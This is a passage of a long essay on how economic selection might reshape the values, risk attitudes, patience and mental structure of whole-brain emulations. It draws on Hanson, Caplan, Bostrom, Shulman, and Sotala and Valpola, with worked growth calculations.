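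Some correlations might not carry over to emulations. Married people may be more productive because their spouses help them, but the contract lawyer's copy starts without her spouse. Other correlations conflict, as with religious people, who seem to be more productive but less innovative. Oesterheld therefore leaves open whether emulations would be more religious than we are, although Hanson says in his summary that they would be.

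Hanson expects low incomes among emulations to bring a partial return to farmers' values. He argues that farming societies used conformity and religion to make people act in ways that did not come naturally, and that these pressures weakened as people grew rich and had less to fear. Emulations would be poor, but he also describes their virtual world as free of intense hunger, cold, illness and pain. If fear of such things kept farmers conformist, low wages alone may not have the same effect. Caplan objected on Econlib that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated today, because richer people are more liberal socially but more conservative economically. Hanson replied that he meant differences between nations, where wealth and culture are strongly correlated. The change he predicts would be a response to poverty, and it could happen without any selection.

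Oesterheld had reservations about the whole list because he expected more regulation than Hanson did. He was also using the predictions to guess at the values of other civilisations, which made them even more uncertain. He wrote that the arguments should shift anyone's probabilities by single percentage points at most.

### Would owners copy the docile?

Caplan expected firms to scan robot-like people, who would have a much narrower range of temperaments. He described them as "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", and thought their copies would be too docile to threaten humanity. When Hanson challenged him to check five random pages of the book, Caplan reported that it was about 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted 19 claims on which he thought Caplan had given a usable verdict. Caplan rejected 12, six of them because he thought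 of emulations as literally robot-like. He expected them to have no personality in the human sense, never to disagree with one another, and to be upset only by disappointing their masters.

Hanson answered that both men expected competition to favour the most productive workers, so the best evidence is the most productive people alive today or in history. None of those he knew were robot-like in Caplan's sense. He had searched the research on productivity and found no claim that such workers do best in modern jobs, and he asked Caplan to name some. His reply is good for jobs that need initiative or persuasion, but less convincing for a spur who reads one contract for three hours and then ends, so different trades might well select different temperaments.

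Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't motivate emulations with threats of pain or death. Hanson replied that threats seem to help only with the most routine physical work, and that the slaves of Stalin and the Nazis were not known for their productivity. In his rejoinder on Econlib (2016), Caplan pointed out that research on motivation mostly studies people who are free to quit. He argued that the labour camps existed more to crush enemies than to produce anything, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly.

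Caplan added an argument specific to copies. Slave owners who misjudge what a worker can do set impossible quotas and waste effort on punishment. An owner who has watched a thousand copies of one person would know exactly what she can do, so he could make precise threats and would seldom need to carry them out. But the same knowledge would also make bonuses more precise. The scientists are also a single example with no control group, and American scientists had already built a bomb without facing execution.

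Caplan's predictions of humble workaholics and of threats do not fit together very well. A humble workaholic needs no threats, and an owner who can choose from thousands of volunteers could copy someone who loves the job and save the cost of guarding frightened workers. Threats would make more sense when someone with a rare skill is unwilling to work. Selection would then favour people who still work well when afraid and don't take revenge when they get the chance.

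### Shared and separate risks

Being willing to let copies end means being willing to take risks, but selection wouldn't favour every kind of risk. We can measure a lineage's wealth by the number of copies it can pay for. If the lineage invests in a venture that is equally likely to multiply its stake by 2.2 or 0.4, the average multiplier is 1.3.

A lineage with 1,000 copies that stakes everything on one shared outcome can then run either 2,200 copies or 400. One win and one loss leave it with 2.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 of what it had, so each round typically multiplies its wealth by √0.88, or about 0.94. After 100 rounds, about three in four lineages would be poorer than when they began, and the typical one would have 1/600 of its original wealth.

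Now suppose each of the 1,000 copies tries the venture with independent results. After one round, the lineage will almost certainly have enough money for between 1,200 and 1,400 copies. If the winners' profits pay for new copies, who also try the venture independently, the lineage will have about 13,800 members after ten rounds. A lineage whose copies all shared the same outcome in each round would typically have about 530.

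Even a shared risk can be worth taking with part of the money. If a lineage stakes a fraction f of its wealth and keeps the rest safe, its average logarithmic growth per round is

½ ln(1 + 1.2f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.6f).

The typical growth factor is highest when f is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Wealth is then multiplied by 1.5 or 0.75 each round, and the typical factor is 1.06. Because wealth multiplies from round to round and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, a lineage that maximises the average logarithm of each round's return gets the fastest typical growth.

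In a footnote to his essay, Hanson suggested that evolution should favour people who are roughly neutral about risks to their long-term wealth, up to nearly the total wealth of the world. He thought this implied roughly logarithmic values for the returns of short, independent periods. Without that limit, someone who cared only about average final wealth would stake everything each time, because extremely rare winning streaks would raise the average so much. A hundred wins in a row would multiply a lineage's wealth by more than 10³⁴, taking it far beyond what the world contains. With the limit, these streaks are worth much less, and so is staking everything.

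The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied the question formally in 1992. Hanson wrote in a mailing-list summary of their result that asexual reproduction selects for investors who have logarithmic utility of wealth, discount the future as little as possible, and hold the beliefs closest to the truth. Blume and Easley measured distance from the truth by relative entropy, which has the same form as Lo and Zhao's formula for the growth that a badly adapted lineage loses.

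A clan of emulations should therefore accept risks to single copies more readily than risks to the whole clan. If Ruth's clan tries a new training method on ten copies, it could lose all ten without much harm. If it trained every copy that way, one failure could harm the whole clan. The same is true of installing an untested software change on every copy, or letting one dishonest copy ruin the clan's reputation with lenders.

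### Patience

The anthropologist Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, asked how much natural selection would make people prefer benefits now to benefits later. He considered a mother who gives something up so that her daughter will benefit a generation later, at the same age. Their relatedness is one half, so by Hamilton's rule a gene for making such gifts spreads only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother loses. If r is the relatedness between giver and receiver, T the length of a generation and ρ the rate of population growth, the yearly return at which the gene just breaks even is

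i = ln(1/r)/T + ρ.

If r = ½, a generation lasts 28.9 years and the population is stable, then i is about 2.4 per cent a year. Rogers thought this agreed reasonably well with long-term interest rates.

His paper isn't about copied minds, but its formula applies to them easily. Between identical copies r is 1, so the first term vanishes. In a stable population, an emulation shaped by selection would value a benefit to a later copy as much as the same benefit to herself today. In a growing population she should still discount the future, because one more copy next year would make up a smaller share of the total. If the population doubles every month, a benefit must double for each month of delay to be worth the wait, so after a year it must be 4,096 times as large.

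Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, showed that the figure of 2 per cent does not follow. Women have daughters at different ages, and a gift that must double over 20 years requires a return of about 3.5 per cent a year, while one that must double over 30 years requires about 2.3 per cent. No single interest rate can balance both gifts. Rogers also treated all offspring as identical when measuring their value, though daughters who receive gifts are better off than those who don't. These errors affect the conclusion about copies less. In Robson and Szentes' own example, a factor of two still appears because only one of two children, on average, carries the parent's gene, and the factor becomes one when every copy carries it.

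Hanson drew this conclusion in a follow-up message, *Re: Evolved Preferences* (1997), and predicted "a future of very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" in place of the impatient young men of science fiction. Peter McCluskey objected that DNA could always have reproduced asexually but evolved sex, despite its considerable disadvantages, because sex produces better adaptation. If people learned to combine parts of different minds and this worked better than copying, relatedness would fall below 1 and some of the impatience might return.

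### Long plans and the desire for descendants

In *Long Views Are Coming*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects continued competition to select for organisations, families or other groups that can plan much further ahead than groups do now, because they would eventually have an advantage over the rest. He observes that animals plan over part of a chase, farmers over a year and modern organisations over a few years at most. One obstacle to longer planning is that people who make fifty-year plans rarely suffer when the plans fail. He suggests that groups of emulations could give long-term decisions to members who run slowly, who would naturally take a longer view because a decade might feel to them like a month.

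In *On Evolved Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson makes the stronger prediction that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. He argues that evolution has so far given humans a jumble of habits and desires that produced offspring in the environments where they evolved. A desire for sex led to enough offspring until people invented contraception. Someone who directly wanted descendants would have noticed the change and acted differently. Hanson thinks a simple abstract aim will guide choices better in varied and changing environments than a long list of desires suited to earlier situations.

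He claims this holds for biological and artificial minds alike, under almost any social system that leaves room for selection. If mobs punish deviants, selection favours people who please the mob, and if a government decides who may reproduce, it favours people who win the government's approval. In both cases, he expects people to seek approval as a means to more descendants. He also thinks it matters little whether single minds or whole teams are copied, since successful teams would value reproducing both themselves and their parts.

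Hanson leaves some details open, such as whether near and distant descendants count equally and how much people would mind risks that affect all their descendants at once. He also accepts that there may be several stable outcomes, including some in which maximising reproduction happens to serve other values, though he doubts these would last.

An abstract aim may not always beat a set of habits. Someone who tries to work out which action will leave the most descendants can get it wrong, while a liking for careful work may produce the right behaviour without calculation. Habits work best when conditions stay the same, so Hanson's argument depends on conditions changing. His prediction also concerns distant descendants. Emulations would begin as scans of people, few of whom care most about how many descendants they have, and a year or two of copying might not change this much.

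### Why a patient person's aims might not matter

There is good reason to doubt that selection would favour any particular final aim. One lineage might want as many members as possible, while another might want to commission an enormous choral work in a thousand years' time. Until then, both do best by earning, saving and reinvesting, and by stopping rivals from taking everything. If they make the same choices about copying, training and leisure, neither outgrows the other. Selection would remove people who spend too early, but it would have little effect on what the patient ones are saving for.

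This works only if minds can plan backwards from a distant aim and pass that aim on to their successors. Animals can do little of either, and humans often have children with different aims. Emulations would pass on their aims far more reliably, but at first they would plan no better than the people they were scanned from.

Shulman considered an extreme case in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. Two civilisations start to settle the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand at almost the same speed and create the happy lives afterwards. Instructions about what to do after arrival might add only a billionth to the huge amount of data their self-copying probes would already carry. If this slowed them by one part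 in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years. Chance differences, such as a collision with a meteorite, would matter more.

In an endless universe, even this tiny handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. But the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race would end. Shulman also expected error correction to keep the Eudaimonians' instructions intact along the way.

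### Racing for the stars

Shulman was responding to a model in which a race to settle space shapes the settlers' behaviour. In Hanson (1998), *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, colonists send seeds from star to star, and whoever arrives first keeps what is there. Let R be the resources a colony has gathered by the time it launches, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Each colony then founds, on average,

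G = R/(C × A)

new colonies. If a colony can afford 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, G is 10. Some of its descendants could leave earlier or fly faster, lose more seeds on the way, and still grow in number. These would pull ahead of the others. At the very front, this continues until G is 1, so that of all the seeds a colony launches, only one is likely to found another colony.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) describes the colonists that selection would produce at the frontier. They spend little on luxuries and neglect what happens to a place after their seeds have left. They tolerate risks to a single seed, because these average out across the frontier, but are warier of risks that affect a whole region. The same distinction applies between a gamble taken by one copy of an emulated mind and one taken by her whole clan.

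Despite the 1998 paper's title, its model doesn't estimate what share of all resources such a race would use up. The model also requires many generations of competing colonists. *Space races* notes that Hanson assumed short trips, which allow evolutionary pressure to build up over generations, whereas settlement by very long trips would involve few generations. As with emulations, strong selection for one type may have little effect if there are too few rounds of selection.

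Hanson's position in 2008 was already fairly close to Shulman's. He wrote that the race selects only weakly against leaving some colonists behind to develop the places it has passed. Long after the front has moved on, life in most of the settled region might therefore depend on what those colonists happened to want. In a comment on Shulman's post, he agreed that patient competitors could keep a large share of the resources if they first competed as aggressively as everyone else, but said this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control".

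It might be easier to build a probe with self-control than to find a person who has it. An emulation who lives frugally for centuries so that her clan can one day be generous may come to love frugality, or forget why she began. The clan could guard against this by restarting an early saved state of her when it was time to spend, but this would work only if the later members still wanted to hand over the money.

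### Costs that cannot wait

Some aims can also slow down those who hold them during the race itself. Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, compares settlers who value pleasure and want to prevent suffering with others who value pleasure and don't mind suffering. Suppose that settling space at full speed causes 3 units of suffering for every 10 units of value. The first group may slow down to avoid the suffering, whereas the second has no reason to.

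Shulman's answer would be to expand first and deal with suffering later. Buhler replies that much of that work can't wait. The settlers would need to prepare for conflicts before they met their rivals, and some of the software that helped them expand might be able to suffer. They would also have to guard their values against corruption from the beginning, since a civilisation that can create great happiness might create great misery after a small error. If they joined the faster group to make it more careful, they would slow it down and lose influence within it.

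He accepts that selection against people who merely want to create something good may be very weak, and claims only that it would be stronger against people who want to avoid causing harm. He is deeply uncertain how much stronger, and his argument doesn't show the size of the difference because he doesn't estimate how much the precautions would disadvantage the people who take them.

The same distinction applies to emulations on Earth. A lineage that plans to pay for a choral work in a thousand years gives up nothing now. One that thinks it wrong to end spurs has to turn down profitable work every day, and one that wants to raise children has to pay for the hardware while they grow up. This may be why Hanson's more persuasive predictions are about how emulations live and work rather than what they hope for in the distant future.

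The longer the competition lasts, the more a present cost matters. If two lineages start with equal wealth and earn the same returns, but one gives away 1 per cent of its wealth each month, that lineage will have 79 per cent of its rival's wealth after two years and 9 per cent after twenty.

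## How selection could change the structure of minds

A mind also pays every month to run parts it seldom uses. The insurance Ruths read contracts all day, but each runs Ruth's whole brain, including whatever she uses to recognise faces, enjoy music and do long division. If someone found a way to leave out the parts a job doesn't need, the cheaper Ruths could multiply faster than the complete ones. Selection would then change the structure of minds as well as their wishes.

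### Outsourcing a mind

Bostrom described how far this might go in a scenario he called "The Mindless Outsourcers". Some people become emulations and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and AI gradually advance until engineers can isolate mental modules, parts of a mind that each do one kind of work, and connect them to modules from other minds, perhaps after some training.

Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which encourages standardisation. Several standards might survive, with some modules specialising in translating between them. Emulations then start to pay for outside abilities. Ruth might rent an arithmetic module for her accounts and a language module to put her thoughts into words. Later she might hand her personal decisions to a certified module that scans her goals and manages her affairs. Bostrom compares people who keep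 doing such things for themselves to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans. They may enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and over time those who use modules outcompete them.

Selection may eventually leave no niche for human-like minds. The economy might consist of single modules, vast colonies of modules, and systems as complex as a human mind but organised quite differently. Bostrom thinks it possible that none of these would be conscious. Most people assume that a corporation has no consciousness beyond that of its staff. If they are right, a system can be complex and productive without being conscious itself. This doesn't show that a colony of modules would lack consciousness, and nobody has a test that could settle the question.

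People already leave arithmetic to calculators without losing any part of their brains. The structure of an emulated mind would change if its operator removed the parts that a rented module replaces. Suppose a complete emulation of Ruth costs $100 a month to run, and a fifth of that goes on abilities she could rent for $3. If her operator can remove the parts that provide those abilities, she costs $83 with the rental. If they are too entangled with the rest of her to remove, she costs $103, and renting is worthwhile only if the new module does the job much better.

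### What outsourcing requires

Bostrom's scenario assumes that engineers can separate modules, that standards work, and that whole minds have no lasting advantage.

There is some evidence for separate modules. Damage to one small area of the adult cortex can destroy colour vision, as Sotala and Valpola (2012) point out in *Coalescing Minds*. But moving an ability into another brain is harder than destroying it. They argue that most of the cortex runs variations of a single algorithm and that its areas specialise through experience. When surgeons rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally handles sound, that area learned to represent images. Each area also has to learn what its neighbours' signals mean. Ruth's arithmetic and language have therefore developed together, and her arithmetic might be useless in a stranger's brain without a lot of retraining.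 If most abilities depend this heavily on neighbouring areas, the first assumption is false.

A standard interface would reduce the retraining. A hundred kinds of module require 4,950 pairings if each must learn to work with every other, but only 100 adaptations if all learn one standard. Sotala and Valpola compare such an interface to a natural language, which takes a long time to learn but then lets strangers communicate. They expect a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension. An emulation could go through this once and pass the result to every copy.

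The standard fails if a close fit between modules matters more than a wide choice of partners. Bostrom raises the possibility that a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and that both might have to fit the module that makes decisions. The most efficient bundle of abilities could then be about the size of a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, because human minds may be the best design only within the limits of biological neurons. Emulated modules could exchange far more data and connect in ways that biological brains can't.

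Whole minds would have a lasting advantage if dealing with outside modules always took more resources than it saved. Bostrom refers to the economics of the firm, which goes back to Ronald Coase's 1937 work. On that theory, a firm does a job itself when finding, bargaining with and checking a supplier would cost more. Ruth may notice that a clause about salvage contradicts a date forty pages earlier because she has read both. Two modules that had each read half the contract would have to identify which details to report to each other.

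The first trade in modules might therefore happen inside a single clan. Ruth's arithmetic module already works with her language module, so her clan could run some copies of her without certain modules and let them consult complete copies. No other clan would have to adopt a standard. These partial minds would be less alien than Bostrom's colonies, though they might be no more complete.

### Linking and merging minds

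The salvage clause shows the value of having knowledge in one mind, but that mind need not be human-sized. Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist who could use a physicist's knowledge but doesn't know which parts to ask about. If their minds were joined, the relevant physics might occur to them without anyone having to ask. Selection could then favour minds larger than ours.

Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, had already argued that a society of separate emulations might not last. He drew on studies of airline cockpits, where the crew overhear the captain discussing a new altitude with flight control and begin to adjust it before the conversation ends. If the captain misses a word, the co-pilot can supply it. The crew works as one system for processing information, and Sotala expected systems with faster internal links to outcompete others. Copies of one person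 would have an early advantage, because a method that links two copies should soon work for all of them, and they have more reason to trust one another.

The later paper explains how a merger might work. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain, and cutting them produces two minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola propose the reverse, joining two brains to merge their minds, which they think would take at least millions of connections. One implant they describe, which let a person control a robotic hand by thought, had only 96 electrodes. If two emulations ran on the same computer, connecting their brains might be no harder than adding a connection within one of them.

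Simply joining two brains would probably produce a mind with only one stream of attention. Areas of the cortex influence their neighbours until most of them represent the same object, which is why people can look straight at something and miss it while concentrating on something else. To maintain several streams, the software would have to keep their short-term activity separate while sharing the lasting changes that store memories. Unlike any biological brain, the resulting mind would have several trains of thought sharing one store of knowledge.

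Sotala and Valpola expect strong selection for people who are willing to merge with other minds. They think an edge of even a tenth of a percentage point could give a worker's type a "multimillionfold" reproductive advantage. Employers would struggle to detect such a small difference, but merging could bring much larger gains. People who don't mind losing their separate identities would be the first to get them.

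They also describe obstacles to merging. Two minds that both want to promote communism might discover after merging that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could create a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join a rival group. Copies made from the same recent saved state would avoid most of these problems, but they would gain the least from merging because they know almost the same things. Merging is most valuable between minds with different knowledge, but it is also hardest and most dangerous between them. Hanson doubted this kind of merger when he argued against superorganisms.

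A smaller step would be to copy only a memory or a skill. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether an operator could do this without transferring values. If so, an operator could install Ruth's skill with contracts in other clans without her politics or her patience, and her skill would no longer help those traits spread. Sotala and Valpola compare this exchange of memories to the way bacteria pass useful genes to one another without preserving a strict genetic identity.

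In the extreme case, merged minds might share almost all their knowledge and differ only in their ultimate goals. The goals would then be the replicators, and the minds would be little more than their carriers. Sotala and Valpola think that an open-ended goal, such as replicating as much as possible, would do better than a narrow one, such as protecting a particular landmark. Goals that combine easily with others would also do well. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests could merge with one devoted to Sweden's, and the merged mind would serve both, with no risk that either side would later break the agreement.

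### Conscious minds without play

In Bostrom's second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers may remain conscious, but humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and other things that people enjoy for their own sake become rare or disappear. This could happen without changes as drastic as separating or merging minds. These activities suited the environments in which humans evolved, but in a different economy the fittest minds might do nothing but dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that keep both consciousness and such enjoyments. They might die out, or keep their numbers while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero.

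Play might survive because it takes a lot of resources. Biologists explain many extravagant traits as signals that are hard to fake. Only a fit peacock can grow and carry an enormous tail, so peahens can judge his fitness by it. Likewise, a good joke shows a quick mind and a lavish party shows wealth. If emulations also had to prove qualities that others couldn't see, music and wit might survive as evidence of those qualities, and perhaps consciousness would too.

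Bostrom gives three replies. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but emulations reproduce by copying. Second, emulations may have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders today check a borrower's bank statements rather than their watch, and an auditor could inspect an emulation's mind directly. Third, an extravagant display need not be valuable in itself, and Bostrom writes that future displays might resemble the toad's croak more than the nightingale's song. Kwakiutl chiefs, for example, competed at potlatch ceremonies on the north-west coast of America by destroying great quantities of their own wealth.

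Hanson's book supports the second reply. He expects emulations to show off less than people do, because they will be poorer and will know one another better. A client who has already hired a thousand copies of Ruth learns little more about her from her jokes. He also describes how one emulation could prove something to another without revealing the evidence. Each puts a spur into a sealed "safe", where one spur can show the other the secret evidence, and only a single yes or no comes out.

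He doesn't expect showing off to vanish, though. Speed will be easy to buy, so emulations will try to impress with clever talk instead of fast talk, and clans will pay young members to do impressive things that many older copies can boast about. In that case the clan would still produce art, but most of its members would live without it, since one copy could write a symphony on behalf of a million others.

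### Is leisure useful?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Hanson's book in 2016 and doubted that emulations would stay recognisably human. He expected employers to suppress emulations' sexual desires almost at once and to use the equivalent of stimulants until workers neither had nor wanted any thought beyond the task in front of them. Hanson quotes the review in his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, including the prediction that emulations would be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman".

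Hanson replies that Alexander underestimates how useful human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind can find hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help people do. Such habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects that repairing and reusing them will make more sense than starting again.

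This argument works well for someone who spends a career among colleagues. It is weaker for spurs, whose tasks often last about an hour. An operator can restart a tired spur instead of giving her a break, and a spur who checks one contract and ends has no use for office friendships. The mind she was copied from may still need rest, curiosity and friends to become good at the job, so selection could keep these needs in the few who train and suppress them in the many who do the work.

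### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson expects early emulations to stay close to human mainly because nobody will know how to redesign them. In his 1994 essay, he compares making an emulation to porting software, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can do this without knowing how the program works, as long as she knows the language it is written in. Similarly, a firm could emulate a brain by modelling its cells correctly, without knowing how they produce a decision. He notes that evolution also mostly left the brain's old systems alone and wrapped new ones around them.

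Hanson's book allows for about 1,000 useful tweaks by the time competition has driven wages close to subsistence. In a later essay, *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) writes that the psychology of emulations may differ from the human average but will usually be near the range of human variation.

Rafal Smigrodzki challenged this on a futurist mailing list. Hanson had compared the brain to old financial software available only as object code, the form a machine runs, without the more readable code its programmers wrote. Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and build themselves from a small number of principles, so engineers need to learn only those principles. He pointed out that a few hundred electrodes and some software can already bypass the spinal cord and several parts of the brain to move a limb. He argued that with access to every cell, engineers should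 be able to keep an emulation's important memories and discard the rest.

Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, answered that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than ordinary software, or whether their principles would work without a great deal of further detail. Old statistical programs also learn from data, yet they are hard to take apart. Programmers often try to reorganise ageing software, with limited success.

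He was right that the electrodes prove little. They show that software can learn to translate some brain signals into movement, but not that anyone could transfer language or judgement from one brain to another. Sotala and Valpola's proposed algorithm doesn't settle the matter in Smigrodzki's favour either. If all cortex learns in much the same way, engineers would have fewer principles to discover and could add fresh cortex that learns to fit in. But a trained area would be shaped by one person's experience, so it would be harder to exchange. On this evidence, modules that people grow to order seem more plausible than modules they swap.

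### Searching for improvements by trial and error

Engineers could also improve a brain without understanding it, by repeatedly altering and testing copies. Shulman proposed this kind of evolutionary search, and Sotala and Valpola think it could overcome many of the technical problems of merging, provided that emulations agree to the alterations and deletions.

Researchers would have a strong incentive to alter emulated minds. A reader who commented on Hanson's reply to Alexander imagined an altered emulation who does the same work with 10 per cent less processing power. The researchers who altered her could charge 5 per cent of her wages, and her copies would still be cheaper than any rival. In a trade with a million workers who each earn about $100 a month, that fee would bring in $5 million a month.

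The cost of finding an improvement depends on how rare improvements are and how hard they are to detect. Suppose one alteration in 10,000 raises output by 1 per cent, and a worker's output varies by about 20 per cent from day to day for other reasons. Testing each alteration on about 6,400 copies for a day would reduce the error in the average to a quarter of a percentage point, which is roughly enough to identify the one that works. Testing all 10,000 would take 64 million days of work and cost about $213 million at $100 a month per copy. A 1 per cent gain would cover that cost in almost 18 years for a clan of a million and in about a week for a clan of a billion. Dropping obvious failures early would reduce the cost.

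Hanson expects trillions of emulations, mostly copied from fewer than a thousand people, so the average clan would have more than a billion members. On these figures, the largest clans could search extensively for improvements, but it is doubtful whether they would keep finding them. Brains tolerate some kinds of damage well, and Sotala and Valpola note that the remaining cortex can make up for a gradual loss of tissue. This suggests that many alterations would do no lasting harm, but they would not necessarily be improvements. Gains found separately may also cancel out when combined.

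A search that makes one small change at a time would probably find a better-tuned Ruth long before it found Bostrom's market in modules. That market depends on interfaces between minds. A partly built interface is useless, and even a complete one has no value until another mind has one too. A clan could install an interface in all its members at once, but someone would have to design it first.

### How long emulations would stay human-like

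Hanson's era lasts only a year or two by the calendar, but that could be long enough to develop a new science of the mind, because he expects the typical emulation to run a thousand times faster than a human. Researchers running at that speed would experience 2,000 years in two calendar years, though anything that depended on building new hardware would seem very slow to them.

Tests would be fast too. A one-day trial for the emulation would take a minute and a half, and a 20-year trial would take about a week. If every change had to pass a 20-year trial before anyone built on it, there would be time for only about 100 changes in succession. Operators in a hurry would use short trials and miss problems that take years to appear, such as a slow loss of interest in other people.

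Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* suggests that the era of emulations might soon give way to something far more radical, perhaps one of Bostrom's scenarios. Emulations might also change themselves before competition forces them to. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum thread, proposes that anyone close to being an emulation would quickly choose to become something else.

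Hanson doesn't rule out deep redesign. He expects researchers to find larger modifications as the economy advances, and to get better at separating the parts of emulated brains and explaining how they work. But he thinks most changes would be small and would have to suit existing jobs and relationships, so minds and jobs would change together. In his reply to Alexander, he defends only the early era that his book describes and offers no assurances about the long term. Bostrom gives no dates, so he and Hanson could both be right if modules can be separated but learning how to do it takes longer than Hanson's era lasts.

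Ordinary AI could also end the human-like period before anyone redesigns emulations. In the same 2016 essay, Hanson guessed that AI would need two to four centuries to do almost all human jobs, which would leave emulations plenty of time. AI has since advanced much faster than that, so the period could be very short or might never begin. If emulations do come first, he expects the developers of other machines to borrow parts of emulated brains once they can separate those parts. Some part of Ruth might then remain in use long after the complete emulation was no longer useful.

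## How the environment directs adaptation, and when change is drift

Renting modules saved Ruth money because they replaced parts of her that cost more to run. A complete emulation cost $100 a month, while the version with rented modules cost $83, of which $80 was hardware and $3 was rent. If hardware became ten times cheaper and the rent stayed the same, the complete version would cost $10 a month and the version with rented modules $11. The complete Ruths would then multiply faster, though neither kind of mind had changed.

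A type is fit only relative to a particular environment. An emulation's environment consists mostly of the jobs on offer, the price of hardware, the law and other emulations, who act as rivals, clients and colleagues. Bostrom argues that laws, institutions and other people's attitudes help determine which types are fit in any society. A type called "weak" is therefore unfit partly because of the rules it lives under.

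### One trait in five markets

Readiness to copy oneself is a good example. Suppose two lineages of equally skilled Ruths each have $10,000 at the start of a month. The eager lineage spends it all on running copies. The wary one spends half on copies and lends out the rest at 2 per cent a month. In the first row of the table, a copy costs $100 a month to run and earns $110. Each later row changes one thing about that market.

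| Market | Eager lineage's money after a month | Wary lineage's money after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Wage $110, hardware $100 | +10% | +6% |
| Clients need fewer contracts, and the wage falls to $95 | −5% | −1.5% |
| Hardware rises to $120 | −8.3% | −3.2% |
| The government taxes each copy $15 a month | −4.3% | −1.2% |
| Other eager clans enter the trade, and the wage falls to $98 | −2% | 0% |

The eager lineage does better only in the first market. When hardware costs $100 and there is no tax, a copy and a loan pay equally well at a wage of $102. Eager lineages spread when the wage is above that, and wary ones spread when it is below. As eager lineages multiply, they push the wage down toward $102, where they stop gaining. The two types could coexist at around that wage until the price of hardware or the tax changed.

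Attitudes can have the same effect. If clients came to fear that every Ruth shared any flaw found in one, they might avoid large clans, and the eager lineage would lose work because of its size.

### Behaviour that suits an earlier world

When the environment changes, a population may keep behaving in ways that suited the old environment. Bostrom describes modern humanity as in evolutionary disequilibrium. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men feel the urge to. Contraception has also weakened the link between sex and having children.

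Bostrom suggests that if technology and society stayed exactly as they are, people might evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong aversion to birth control, and that cultural evolution might produce these traits before genetic evolution did. He points to the Hutterites, a religious group opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average. But technology and society keep changing, so the population is always adapting to conditions that have partly disappeared.

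Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime". In his view, foragers evolved many false beliefs, but these mostly led to useful behaviour in their surroundings. People still show off through art and politics as foragers did, and they have weak defences against manufactured food, drugs and advertising. Wealth protects them from the consequences. Hanson's main evidence is low fertility in rich countries. Richer people tended to have more children in farming societies, but now they tend to have fewer. This is good evidence that behaviour doesn't maximise descendants today, but it doesn't show how quickly selection could change that.

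Hanson's estimates of past growth give a rough idea of the speed required. In the table, a human generation is 25 years, and each doubling of the economy counts as a similar amount of change, which is a crude assumption.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Generations, or rounds of copying, per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 250,000 years | 10,000 |
| Farmers | 1,000 years | 40 |
| Industry | 15 years | 0.6 |
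| Emulations, if firms choose whom to copy monthly | 1 month | 1 |
| Emulations, if firms choose whom to copy daily | 1 month | 30 |

Hanson argued in 1994 that fast copying would let Darwinian evolution catch up with a changing world. On these figures, evolution would keep up much better than it does now. But even daily choices would give selection fewer rounds per doubling than it had in the farming era, when Hanson thinks genetic selection was already falling behind. Each round could be much stronger, though, because a firm can replace its whole workforce in a morning, while differences in family size usually change a human population slowly.

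Faster copying also makes the environment change faster, because so much of it consists of other emulations. A lineage with a 10 per cent advantage grows from 1 per cent of the population to 9 per cent in 24 rounds. If the market then changes and puts it at an equally strong disadvantage for 24 rounds, it returns to 1 per cent, so there is no net change even though selection operated in every round.

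Learning might keep up with changes that are too fast for selection. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would experience about 83 years during each month-long doubling. That would give her time to notice that the market had changed and to retrain, although some of her desires might be much harder to change than her skills.

### If innovation ends

Hanson expects the lag to disappear eventually because he expects the world to stop changing so quickly. If an economy doubled every 15 years for a million years, it would grow by a factor with about 20,000 digits, which seems physically impossible. He concludes that useful discoveries must become extremely rare on cosmic timescales, and that our distant descendants will have time to adapt very well to whatever stays the same.

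Their behaviour would then be close to a local optimum, where no small change would leave more descendants, though a very different way of life might. A clan that works ten-hour days might leave fewer descendants if it switched to nine or eleven, even if it would leave more by restarting everyone each hour. If the steps between the two are all harmful, selection alone may never get from one to the other. Populations that started with different habits could end up with different habits, each hard to improve through small changes.

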